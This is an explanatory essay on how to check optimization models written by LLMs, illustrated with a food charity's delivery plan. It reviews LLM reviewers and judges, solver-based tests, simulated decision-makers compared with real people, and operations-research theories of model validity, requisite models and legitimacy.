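A pilot test can expose a wrong assumption that everyone shares. Britain's Coastal Command once set its aircraft's depth charges to explode at 100 feet. It chose that depth because submarines dived at 2 feet per second and had been out of sight for about 50 seconds on average when the aircraft attacked. The arithmetic was correct, but only 1% of attacks destroyed the submarine.

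Naval Gazing explains that the calculation had missed the submarine's turn underwater, which after 50 seconds put it too far away for the charge to hurt it at any depth. The calculation had also missed that in 40% of attacks the submarine was still at or near the surface, so an explosion at 100 feet was much too deep. Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet and stopped attacking submarines that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds. The success rate rose sevenfold. The poor results had shown that something was wrong, but finding the cause required a study of individual attacks.

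The charity could pilot its plan for a few weeks before relying on it, but that would test the model only under the conditions during those weeks. In January, the missing 10 hours would be obvious within days, but a July pilot wouldn't reveal the problem because village parcels take 2 hours then.

Small differences take much longer to detect. Suppose the weekly total varies with a standard deviation of 8 parcels for reasons unrelated to the plan, and a new plan raises the average by 4 parcels a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the charity would need about 63 weeks with each plan, or more than two years in total. Alibaba could measure a 4.5% change in packing time because it handles so many packages.

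Some decisions don't allow a pilot. A city can't realistically try out a power station for a month, and people may reject a plan before it takes effect, as happened with Boston's school start times.

### When the count improves and the aim does not

The final outcome is often slow or expensive to measure, so organizations measure a stand-in, called a proxy. The charity's proxy is the parcel count, which the drivers can report the same evening.

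Suppose 60% of the town households on the charity's list would get food from another food bank if the charity didn't come, while the village households have nowhere else to go. A plan of 60 town parcels and 20 village parcels then keeps 44 households from going short, 24 in town and 20 in the villages. The solver's plan of 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels keeps 42 from going short, 32 in town and 10 in the villages. Switching to the solver's plan raises the charity's weekly count from 80 parcels to 90, but two more households go short.

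This would count as a success in a pilot scored by the number of parcels delivered, and in a simulation with the same score, however accurate its roads and weather. The charity would discover the problem only by asking households that got a parcel what they would have eaten without it, and asking the other households what they ate.

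## Whether AI can stand in for the reviewer or the decision-maker

Most checks that look beyond the written description, such as asking households what they ate, take people and time. The charity has no analyst to read its model, and the manager may have an hour a week for planning. A second LLM can read the description and the model in seconds, at any time. It could review the model in place of an expert, or play the manager so that developers can test an AI modeller before real managers use it.

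Unlike the solver tests, an LLM reviewer reads the description, so it can notice that the model omits the charity's 100 hours. It also has an easier job than the LLM that wrote the model, because it only has to compare two texts. But as Li and Hai point out, this kind of review uses a language model to certify a language model. The main objection is that the reviewer may misread a phrase in the same way as the LLM that wrote the model, and no theorem limits how often this happens.

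How much a reviewer helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the LLM that wrote the model. Suppose the LLM gets 20 models in 100 wrong, and the reviewer misses one fault in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the LLM's mistakes, 2 faulty models get through, but if the reviewer misreads half of the descriptions that the LLM misread, 10 do.

### Comparing the description, the formulas and the code

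Many LLM reviewers look for disagreements between documents. *SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this by rebuilding the description from the code. An LLM first lists the constraints and the objective as separate statements and writes a piece of code for each. It then reads the code, states what each piece does, and compares this with the original statement. If the charity's code contained t + 2v ≥ 100, the rebuilt statement would be that the drivers work at least 100 hours, which contradicts the original. SAC-Opt rewrites only the pieces that don't match, then compares again. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.7% across seven collections of problems, and by 21.9% on the one that gained most.

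SAC-Opt can also compare the statements using a numerical score for how similar two sentences are. That seems risky, since "at most 100 hours" and "at least 100 hours" differ by only one word. A more basic limit is that SAC-Opt checks only what is on the first list. If the LLM leaves the hours off that list, SAC-Opt doesn't write code for them or check for them.

*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks that first step. The system writes a specification, then formulas, then code, and an LLM reviews each before the next stage begins. After five rounds of review, the system moves on even if the reviewer still finds problems. In one case, the formulas applied a capacity limit to the stock at the end of the month instead of the stock right after a purchase. The code contained the same error, and the solver could report only that no plan was feasible. The LLM reviewing the formulas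 found the cause.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of five runs solved 89.9% of the problems in IndustryOR with the reviewers and 78.8% without them. On 150 harder problems that the researchers wrote, the figures were 87.3% and 69.3%. Reviewing the formulas helped most. The reviewers also improved another team's system, raising its average accuracy on the harder problems from 52.0% to 70.2%. On IndustryOR, however, they nearly doubled the amount of text the LLM had to process.

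TriVAL also lists the ambiguities in a description, but an LLM then resolves them itself, using the context and the usual modelling conventions. If it decided that the villages have no guaranteed minimum, the later reviewers would check the formulas and the code against that decision, and the manager would not be told. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may still fail on ambiguous formulations and subtle violations.

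*OptArgus* reviews finished models instead of helping to write them. A coordinating LLM decides which of four specialists to consult. One examines the objective, one the variables, and one the constraints, while the fourth checks whether the code matches the formulas. They work from a list of 83 kinds of error. A fixed procedure then removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest. If none remain, the system reports nothing.

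To test it, experts labelled the errors in 6,292 models written by 13 LLMs. For one of these LLMs, 31.1% of the models with the right optimal value contained an error, compared with the 6% that Li and Hai could confirm for a small LLM. One reason for the difference may be that the experts also counted faults that do no harm with the current data, such as a missing limit that the best plan doesn't reach, or a variable that allows fractions when the best plan happens to use whole numbers.

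LLM reviewers often report faults that aren't there. On 484 models that experts had confirmed as correct, a single LLM with the same list of errors reported a fault in 51.7%, while OptArgus did so in 14.7%. On the LLM-written models, OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the single LLM. F1 combines the share of faulty models that a reviewer flags with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that flagged 62% of the faulty models, and was right in 62% of its flags, would score 0.62. OptArgus is therefore accurate enough to help an expert decide which models to read first, but a manager couldn't rely on it alone.

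### Reviewing the plan and writing tests

An LLM can also review what the model recommends. In *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one LLM puts the solver's plan into words and another looks for absurdities, such as a reservoir that sends out more water than it receives. If the charity's model lacked the hours limit, the second LLM would read a plan for 80 town parcels and 40 village parcels, and could work out that it takes 160 hours.

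Opt-Verifier's other check compares the model with the classic type of problem it resembles. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to maximize the flow through a network of reservoirs. It left out the rule that water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it, because the description didn't mention this. When the researchers had it treat the task as a standard "maximum flow" problem, it supplied the rule. An LLM can therefore fill in some missing requirements that many problems share, but this check wouldn't supply one specific to a single case, such as the manager's 20 village parcels.

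With both checks, GPT-4o-mini solved 45% of the problems in IndustryOR. Without the check against the problem type, it solved 29%, and without the check of the plan, 41%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reviewers directly. They damaged each of 30 correct models in nine different ways, making 270 faulty ones. They report a precision (the share of rejections that were justified) of 83% to 93%. But nine in ten of the models were faulty, so a reviewer that rejected every model would have had a precision of 90%. Both checks scored below that on the hardest problems. The structure check was also helped by comparing each model with a hand-checked structure, which a user wouldn't have.

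Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, consider direct review by an LLM inherently error-prone. They have LLMs write tests, which a computer then runs:

1. An LLM reads the description and defines the form that any answer must take, such as a number of parcels for each area. The tests can then apply to different models, whatever their variables are called.
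2. An LLM writes the tests. One might be that with only 60 hours, the charity delivers 60 parcels.
3. An LLM builds a trial model. If the model fails a test, the system writes new tests and a new model, until the two agree or it runs out of attempts.
4. An LLM makes a mutant of the trial model, for example by writing 90 hours instead of 100. If a test now fails, the tests have caught it.

On 97 word problems, with two runs each, the tests caught 76% of the mutants when the LLM o1-preview did all the work, and 69% when GPT-4o built the trial models. When the researchers applied the tests to nine models from outside the loop, the tests rejected both faulty models, but also two of the seven correct ones.

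Some mutants are harder to catch than others. Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that if someone changes one constraint at random, a test of the best plan catches the change with a probability of at least d/m, where m is the number of constraints and d is the number that the best plan meets exactly. The proof assumes that changing any of those d constraints rules the plan out. The charity's best plan uses all the available hours and meets all of the town's demand, but not all of the villages' demand, so d/m is 2/3. The test could easily miss an error in the village limit.

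A high score on mutants doesn't guarantee that the trial model was correct. Suppose the LLM believes that a village parcel takes 1 hour, and writes both the tests and the trial model using that figure. If the correct figure is 2 hours, a mutant that uses it would fail the tests, and the tests would get credit for catching an error. This is probably not the usual case, since Zadorojniy and colleagues judged 87 of their 97 trial models to be correct. One practical advantage of tests over a reviewer's opinion is that a manager who can't read formulas can still judge whether 60 hours should be enough for 60 parcels.

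### LLM judges against solver tests

Li and Hai compared LLM judges with their sound solver tests. They used 132 mutants, 12 for each of eleven types of error, and 60 correct models. Each judge read the problem and the model, then judged the model correct or incorrect.

| Reviewer | Mutants flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
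| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five verdicts | 93.2% | 11.7% |
| Sound solver tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |

The best judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught about twice as many mutants as the solver tests. Part of the gap comes from 24 harmless mutants, with a doubled objective or a redundant constraint, which the solver tests can't detect. Without those mutants, the solver tests caught 58.3% and the judge caught 97.2%.

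Li and Hai drew the 60 models from those that had already passed the solver tests, so the tests were certain to score perfectly on the correct models. This matters little, because none of the 326 correct models in the full set had failed.

Most of the judges' false alarms came from marking models wrong for allowing fractions, although the experts' formulations allowed them too. The judges may have had a point, since some quantities, such as parcels, only make sense as whole numbers. OptArgus's experts did count a missing whole-number rule as an error, so a judge's false alarm rate depends partly on who wrote the reference answers. But the judges were as confident in these verdicts as in their correct ones, so their confidence wouldn't have helped a user tell the two apart.

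The five-vote results suggest that an LLM repeats some of its own mistakes. If false alarms had been independent, each with a 20% chance, a majority of five would have wrongly flagged three or four of the 60 correct models, but it flagged seven. Excluding the 24 harmless mutants, the vote caught 105 of 108, the same number as a single verdict. Asking the same LLM again removes some careless errors, but it is no substitute for a reviewer with different weaknesses. Letting the judge reason at length raised the false alarm rate to 30.0% and caught no more mutants than the vote.

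Li and Hai suggest putting failed solver tests first, because they amount to proofs, and treating any other faults the judge reports as advice for a person to look into. Together the two methods caught 106 of the 108 mutants, 62 by both methods, 43 by the judge alone and 1 by the solver tests alone. The solver tests therefore found only one more fault than the judge did alone, but they turned more than half of the judge's correct reports into proofs.

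The judge also did well on mistakes an LLM had made by itself. Li and Hai gave the judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, 5,769 models written by Qwen2.5-7B, about a third of which had the right optimal value. It flagged 96.5% of the models with the wrong value, but also 35.6% of those with the right one. By these figures, about 90% of the models it passed had the right value, compared with about a third of all the models.

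But in this test, a strong LLM checked the work of a much weaker one. A manager who already uses the best available LLM to write the decision model has no stronger LLM to review it.

### Playing the decision-maker

A reviewer compares the model with the description, while a simulated decision-maker stands in for the person who gave the description. Drossman and colleagues used simulated people for their school scheduling conversations because a study with real people would have been expensive and hard to repeat. When someone designs a better AI modeller, they can test it with the same simulated people, whereas the same real principals and parents may not be available.

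Simulating people also makes success measurable. Drossman and colleagues wrote each simulated person's utility function, so they could calculate how far a conversation fell short of the best schedule, which nobody could do for a real person. OR-Clarify's designers can also measure success, because they know which facts they withheld.

Simulating the decision-maker is convenient but requires strong assumptions. The simulated person's utility function stays the same throughout the conversation. Their answers are consistent with it, though sometimes vague, and they have a tool that checks whether a schedule is the best one. A real parent may change their mind, exaggerate to get a better deal, or not know whether a better schedule exists.

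The experiment is also limited because every simulated person had the same three kinds of aim, all of which the tailored AI modeller could handle from the start. Nobody cared about anything else, such as whether siblings at different schools start at the same time. The experiment could therefore measure how well an AI modeller learns which familiar aims matter most, but not whether it would discover an aim that the model lacks.

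### Comparing simulated people with real ones

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons of human and AI users in conversation as scarce. The following year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a large one (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). They took 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, from a benchmark in which an LLM normally plays the customer. They had 451 people, in three separate groups, play the customers instead, and compared them with 31 LLMs. The same AI agent served all the customers.

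The researchers scored each LLM from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the real people. The score averages six measures: how the customers write, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four LLMs specially trained to imitate users or behave like people scored lower, from 46.9 to 67.2.

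The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while real people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulated customers also gave the agent higher ratings. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

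Some LLMs playing the customer produced agent success rates close to those with real people. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared how often the agent succeeded in each group. The average gap between real and simulated customers was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of real people. For the newer GPT-5.1, the gap was 17.2 points.

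Drossman and colleagues expect better LLMs to simulate decision-makers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues found this trend within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other LLMs. They also cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues that found better assistants don't make better simulated users. This may be because developers train assistants to be clear and helpful, which customers often aren't.

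Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks were easier than planning in that each real participant received a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and didn't have to work out what they wanted. A manager with half-formed wishes could differ even more from a simulated one.

These results suggest that the 65.1% success rate in the school scheduling conversations is higher than it would be with real people. Their implications for the comparison between a conversation and a single exchange are less clear. If real people reveal less at the start, a single exchange would do even worse with them, and a conversation would add more. But real people also get tired and leave, which would reduce the benefit of a long conversation.

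### Whether the manager could review the model

If an LLM can't certify the model, the manager may have to check it. None of these studies measured how many faults people without modelling training find in an LLM-built model. In Drossman and colleagues' experiment, even the principal who agreed to leave a preschool without a start time was an LLM.

The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. According to a 2023 survey cited by Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 81% of Gurobi's users had advanced degrees and nearly half specialized in operations research, so the people who have read such models until now are mostly experts. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of the AI agent had little to do with whether the company's database ended up in the right state, so people may be satisfied with a conversation in which the agent did the wrong thing. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch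 mainly to a weakness in the automatic database check, and later audits did find faults in the benchmark.

An explanation can also hide a fault in the model. If an LLM explains the charity's model from the description, it will tell the manager that the drivers work at most 100 hours, even if the code has no such limit. An explanation rebuilt from the code alone, as in SAC-Opt, would not mention the limit, but the manager would have to notice that it was missing. A concrete plan is probably easier to judge. The manager may not understand t + 2v ≤ 100, but is likely to know that the drivers can't deliver 80 town parcels and 40 village parcels in a week.

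An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who regularly make the same kind of decision, such as how to plan deliveries or staff shifts, and an expert would work with each person until both agreed on a good model. An LLM would build a separate model from the person's first description. The researchers would record the mistakes the LLM made and deliberately add others, such as a missing limit or an outdated travel time.

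They would then randomly divide the participants into three groups. One would see only the recommended plan, one would also get the LLM's explanation, and one would also get a report from an LLM reviewer. Each person would decide whether to use the plan and state how sure they were. If the explanation made people more confident in faulty plans without helping them find more faults, it would be falsely reassuring them. The researchers would need about 170 people with faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of picking up a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 65%.

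LLM reviewers would examine the same models without human help. Some would be the LLM that wrote the model and others would be LLMs from other developers, which would show how far their blind spots overlap. Simulated versions of the participants would also go through the whole procedure. If they ranked the three ways of presenting a plan in the same order as real people did, developers could keep using them to compare designs, even if the percentages were wrong.

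## Whether there is a fixed aim to check against

A model can miss what the charity's manager wants only if the manager has a fixed aim. Drossman and colleagues could assume that each simulated person had one because they had written that person's utility function, but nobody has written a utility function for the manager.

Suppose the manager sees the plan with 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels, and only then decides that the villages must get at least 20. The manager may have wanted this all along and forgotten to mention it, like the business students who left out about half of their objectives. If so, the LLM's first model was wrong. But the manager may have had no view about the villages until seeing the plan, in which case the first model matched everything the manager wanted when the LLM wrote it.

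Operations researchers have argued for decades about what makes a model valid, and their answers treat this case differently.

### A real problem and a real preference

The founders of operations research wanted a model to represent the system under study. Lane (1995), in *The Folding Star*, traces this view to Russell Ackoff's work in 1956 and adds that people then took a model's usefulness for granted and hardly mentioned it. In 1967, Naylor and Finger wrote that validating a model "means to prove the model to be true". They chose a model's variables by reasoning, tested them statistically, and then judged the model by its predictions.

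That works for the village delivery time, which the manager can compare with the drivers' logs, but no log contains the right objective function. *The role of validation in optimization models for forest management* (2024), a review of 46 studies, points out that an optimization model is about what ought to happen, so there is usually no "correct solution" to compare it with.

Theories of preference elicitation assume that a person's utility function exists before anyone asks about it, so the size of a model's error is the regret its recommendation causes. This assumption would be false for someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would have to have a higher utility than itself.

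Gass (1983), in *Decision-Aiding Models*, extended the idea of validity to models for public policy. As Lane summarizes it, Gass's version has three parts:

- Technical validity means that the structure, data, code and predictions are right.
- Operational validity means that the recommendation survives changes in the parameters and that the real system responds as the model indicates.
- Dynamic validity means that people can easily review and update the model, as the charity would have to do every winter.

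Most of this still concerns the world rather than the person. But Gass also thought that confidence in a model belongs to a particular user rather than to the model. In *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen see a problem with basing validity on confidence, because the same model could then be valid for one user and invalid for another, and a model that nobody has used yet would have no validity.

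### A purpose agreed with the client

Other researchers accept that validity depends on who is using the model and what for. Landry, Malouin and Oral (1983), in *Model validation in operations research*, argued that without a context, validity "has no ground on which it can stand". They wanted analysts to check a model at every stage of building it, and separated five kinds of validity. Applied to the charity, they look like this:

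| Kind of validity | Where it enters | A question for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Turning the situation into a shared picture of the problem | Is the problem how many parcels to deliver, or who goes short? |
| Logical | Turning that picture into formulas and code | Does the model include the hours limit? |
| Experimental | Solving the model | How much does the plan change if the hours change? |
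| Operational | Turning the solution into a decision | Can the manager and the drivers use this plan? |
| Data | Throughout | Does a village parcel really take 2 hours? |

The checks in the earlier stages of an LLM's work mostly concern logical validity. The village minimum belongs under conceptual validity, where this approach differs most from the older one. According to Pala and colleagues, Robert Sargent, who proposed a similar scheme, wanted to test the conceptual model with mathematics and statistics. Landry, Malouin and Oral instead asked whether the model represented the situation as the people involved saw it. They accepted that analysts and users with different backgrounds could build different models of the same situation.

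Peter Checkland went further and treated the models in his approach as devices for debate, not descriptions of the world. In his view, they only have to be relevant to the topic and competently built. Pala and colleagues object that the people who build such a model also judge it, so the check isn't independent.

The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips proposed a rule for when to stop revising a model. *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) defines a requisite model as one whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who own the problem look at the model's results, and if something makes them uneasy, they and the analyst develop the model further. They also vary its numbers to provoke new intuitions, and the model is requisite when no new ones arise. On this theory, the model represents an understanding the group is still forming, so it makes little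 sense to ask whether the first version matched an aim the group already had.

Decision-makers don't have to agree on every number for a model to be requisite. *Requisite decision modelling* describes a company that had to decide whether to keep an old product that the government might ban or launch a new one that might lose customers to competitors using microchips. The directors made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the model switched from the new product to the old one. By then, none of them believed all the assumptions, so they could prefer the new product without agreeing on exact figures.

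The weakness of this stopping rule is that a manager may have no new intuitions simply because they are tired. The theory's recommended safeguards against shallow agreement are problem owners who hold varied views and argue against one another, and a specialist who stays neutral. A manager working alone with a chatbot gets at most a neutral specialist.

### Whether preferences exist before the question

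Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, watched 72 management students choose among 33 washing machines and then among 43 homes in Helsinki. A program showed each student a few options. The student picked a favourite and set new targets, and the program showed a few more. Students could continue for as long as they liked.

One student first chose a $473 washing machine that took 65 minutes per wash over a $395 one that took 76 minutes. In the next round, with both machines on the screen again, the student chose the cheaper one. With the washing machines, 32% of the students contradicted an earlier choice at least once, and 18% did so with the homes. These rates are high, given that the students went through only about two rounds on average. Two of the three researchers suspected that the students hadn't taken the task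 seriously, so they tried it themselves and also contradicted their earlier choices.

The students may have contradicted themselves because they were exploring, since picking a favourite didn't commit them to anything. Korhonen and colleagues doubt this because the sessions were short. A student may also have liked two machines equally but had to pick one. The researchers can't rule this out, and it would make most of the contradictions harmless.

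They favour a third explanation, which comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose. People judge an option by what they would gain or lose compared with what they have now, and losses weigh more. For example, suppose the charity's manager counts a village parcel as worth two town parcels, but feels losses 1.5 times as strongly as gains:

- Going from 60 town and 20 village parcels to 40 and 30 gains 10 village parcels, worth 20, and loses 20 town parcels, which feel like 30.
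- Going back gains 20 town parcels, worth 20, and loses 10 village parcels, which also feel like 30.

The manager will therefore keep whichever of the two plans came first. This would explain why people stop so early. With slightly different assumptions, it can also explain why their choices cycle. Korhonen and colleagues built a four-option example in which an imaginary person who weighs losses 7.5% more than gains prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If losses weigh more than 1.5 times as much as gains, the same person keeps whichever option they start with.

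The researchers could test this on 45 students who had completed enough rounds with the homes. A model in which losses weigh at least as much as gains fitted the choices of 39 students, and an ordinary weighted sum was enough for 19 of those 39. This supports the explanation only modestly, because a flexible model can easily fit a handful of choices.

Korhonen and Wallenius observed in 1997 that people discover their preferences as they go. Ceyhan takes this as a challenge to any test that treats a person as a stable utility function and counts only the best plan under that function as a success. The simulated users of ParetoChat, however, did have such a function.

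People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Wallenius (2018), in *Behavioral Issues in Multiple Criteria Decision Making*, describes an experiment in which people ranked four criteria by importance and researchers also estimated the weights of those criteria from people's choices between pairs of options. The stated and estimated rankings had a median correlation of only about 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

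The two questions may measure different things, so people may still have weights to report. A weight applies to one unit of a criterion, so its effect on a choice depends on how much the options differ on that criterion. If every plan sent between 18 and 20 parcels to the villages, a manager who considered the villages most important could still sensibly choose based on the town. Wallenius thinks that multiplying each weight by its criterion's range may come closer to what people mean by importance.

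Another of Wallenius's experiments found considerable stability in people's choices. Participants made 20 choices between pairs of options, and the researchers used the first ten to estimate a weighted sum. The weighted sum predicted the next ten correctly 88% of the time for people whose first ten choices had been consistent with one, and 81% of the time for the others. Guessing would be right half the time. But all the choices used the same type of question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different method would have found the same weights.

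These results count against the idea that people have a complete utility function that any method can measure, but they don't show that people have no aims before someone asks. An aim can be definite in some respects and open in others. The manager may always have wanted the villages to get a fair share without ever having considered whether that means 15 parcels or 25. A plan with no village parcels would then contradict something the manager already wanted, but a model's choice between 15 and 25 couldn't contradict the manager's aim until the manager had decided. The view that aims are partly open seems to fit the evidence best, since people's choices are largely predictable but often change when two options are close.

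### People the client does not speak for

So far, only the manager's opinion has counted, although the villagers eat the food. Landry, Banville and Oral (1996) argued in *Model legitimisation in operational research* that a valid model is not necessarily acceptable to the organization meant to use it. Acting on a model's recommendation affects people, so the model also has to be legitimate. Landry et al. described legitimacy as conformity with a "code" of values, norms and symbols.

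Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, complain that the earlier authors never made clear what this code is. They give examples of models that passed every technical check and still ran into trouble. Around 1970, New York's fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to work out where fire stations should go. The study succeeded technically, but political controversy and disputes with the unions greatly reduced the effect of its recommendations. (Boston's school start times met a similar fate.)

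The head of IT at a large Italian company almost rejected Tsoukiàs's model for buying software as too complicated for the staff, but accepted it after learning that it ran on a spreadsheet. The analysts had used a spreadsheet only because it was a quick way to build a prototype.

People disagree about what makes a decision legitimate. In some theories it depends on the procedure, and in others on the result. If all 120 households that want a parcel voted on the delivery plan, the 80 in town could outvote the 40 in the villages and take every parcel. That plan might be legitimate if only the procedure matters, but it might not be if the result matters.

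Meinard and Tsoukiàs propose a test that draws on both. A decision model is legitimate if someone can give a justification for it that convinces the people concerned, and has actively looked for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, including from people outside the process. The search for counterarguments is required because, if convincing people were enough, the most manipulative analyst would have the most legitimate model.

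Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply this to COMPAS, software that gives American judges a risk score for defendants. People have argued at length about whether its treatment of race is fair, but fairness has several formal definitions, many of them incompatible. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think another complaint is easier to address: the software imposed one idea of fairness without explaining or discussing it. By the same reasoning, a charity's model that maximizes t + v has a legitimacy problem even if equal weights are a reasonable choice, because nobody has defended them to the people at either end of the road.

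Looking for counterarguments won't necessarily help the villages. Raising their share from 10 parcels to 20 takes parcels away from 20 households in town, who might object just as strongly. It is also unclear how long the manager has to keep looking. Meinard and Tsoukiàs reply that no justification can answer every possible objection, so any justification is provisional. They also acknowledge that the manager might convince a village's representative, such as the head of its council, without convincing the villagers.

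### What each view means for a check

The three views lead to different checks:

| View of validity | What counts as a discrepancy | Whose objection counts | When checking may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a real preference | The decision-maker already preferred another feasible plan | The decision-maker's, though it may be a mistake | When the remaining loss in utility is small |
| Fitness for an agreed purpose | The model doesn't do the job that the analyst and the client agreed on | The client's and the analyst's | When further changes prompt no new intuitions |
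| Legitimacy | Nobody can justify the plan to the people it affects | Anyone's, including people outside the process | Only provisionally, because a new objection can reopen the matter |

All three views imply that the model should change when the manager adopts the village minimum after seeing the plan, but they differ on what went wrong. If the manager already wanted the minimum, an evaluation should count its absence against the LLM, or at least against the LLM's interview. If seeing the plan created the wish, the LLM did something useful by showing the plan, much as Brill thought models should.

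The two views also differ on how far to trust the new minimum. On the real-preference view, 20 is an estimate, and a different first plan might have led the manager to say 15 or 30. Korhonen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from several points. For the charity, the LLM could show the manager the plan with 20 town parcels and 40 village parcels and check whether the manager still settles on 20. On the agreed-purpose view, the figure needs no such test unless someone feels uneasy about it.

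However, pointing out contradictions can put people off. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, warn that difficult questions can leave people feeling that their judgements are less coherent than they had thought. Some find this distressing and may reject the whole analysis. If a chatbot told the manager "you said the opposite ten minutes ago", the manager might stop answering before it had collected any useful information.

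The views differ more sharply about villagers whom nobody asked. If validity means agreement with the manager's preference, the villagers' wishes matter only if the manager cares about them, so the model could be valid even if every household was unhappy with it. The agreed-purpose view gives the same result unless the manager brings the villagers into the discussion. Their objection is a fault in its own right only under the legitimacy view.

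One could reply that an LLM that faithfully builds what an unfair manager wants has made no modelling mistake, and that calling the result invalid would confuse a complaint about the manager's aim with one about the model. Landry, Banville and Oral partly agree, since they treat validation and legitimation as distinct but overlapping activities. In practice, the overlap is large. A villager may know that the only shop has closed, which could change what the manager wants. If households refuse the deliveries, the plan fails by the manager's own standard.

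*On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2017) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that could help sort such objections. A critic can dispute the facts, the norms that someone claims to follow, or that person's sincerity. An objection like "The road takes three hours in winter" can be checked against the logs, but answering "You promised every village a delivery" requires an argument about obligations, which no amount of data on the manager's preferences can replace.

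### Observations that would favour one view

An experiment could test whether the aim exists beforehand. Researchers would recruit managers who make this kind of decision and randomly choose whether each first sees a plan that favours the town or one that favours the villages. Each manager would then revise the plan until satisfied. The researchers would also ask each manager for a minimum directly, infer one from the manager's choices between pairs of plans, and repeat everything a month later.

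If managers have a fixed aim and merely report it imprecisely, their answers will vary, but groups that see different plans first should have about the same average. If the average depends on which plan came first, the procedure itself is affecting the answers. This wouldn't prove that the managers had no fixed aim, because the first plan could bias their reports without changing the aim.

The next step would be to show the managers their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. If managers from both groups converged on similar figures and kept to them a month later, they probably had an aim that the first plan had obscured. If they defended whatever figure they had reached, the agreed-purpose view would seem more plausible. Korhonen and colleagues never told the students about their contradictions or tested whether they would change their answers.

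The students contradicted themselves less often about homes than about washing machines. Homes mattered more to them, and many were looking for a flat at the time. People may have firmer preferences about decisions they care about, but the homes always came after the washing machines, and the two sets of options differed in other ways.

Researchers could find out whether charities that consult the recipients change their plans more often or carry them out with less trouble, and that would be a practical reason to consult them. But no experiment of this kind could show whether the villagers' objections ought to count. Meinard and Tsoukiàs also doubt that there is usually a "fact of the matter" about what people consider legitimate, since many form an opinion only when someone asks. The villagers may have no view on how many parcels would be fair until the charity shows them a plan, and their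 answer could then depend on which plan they see first.
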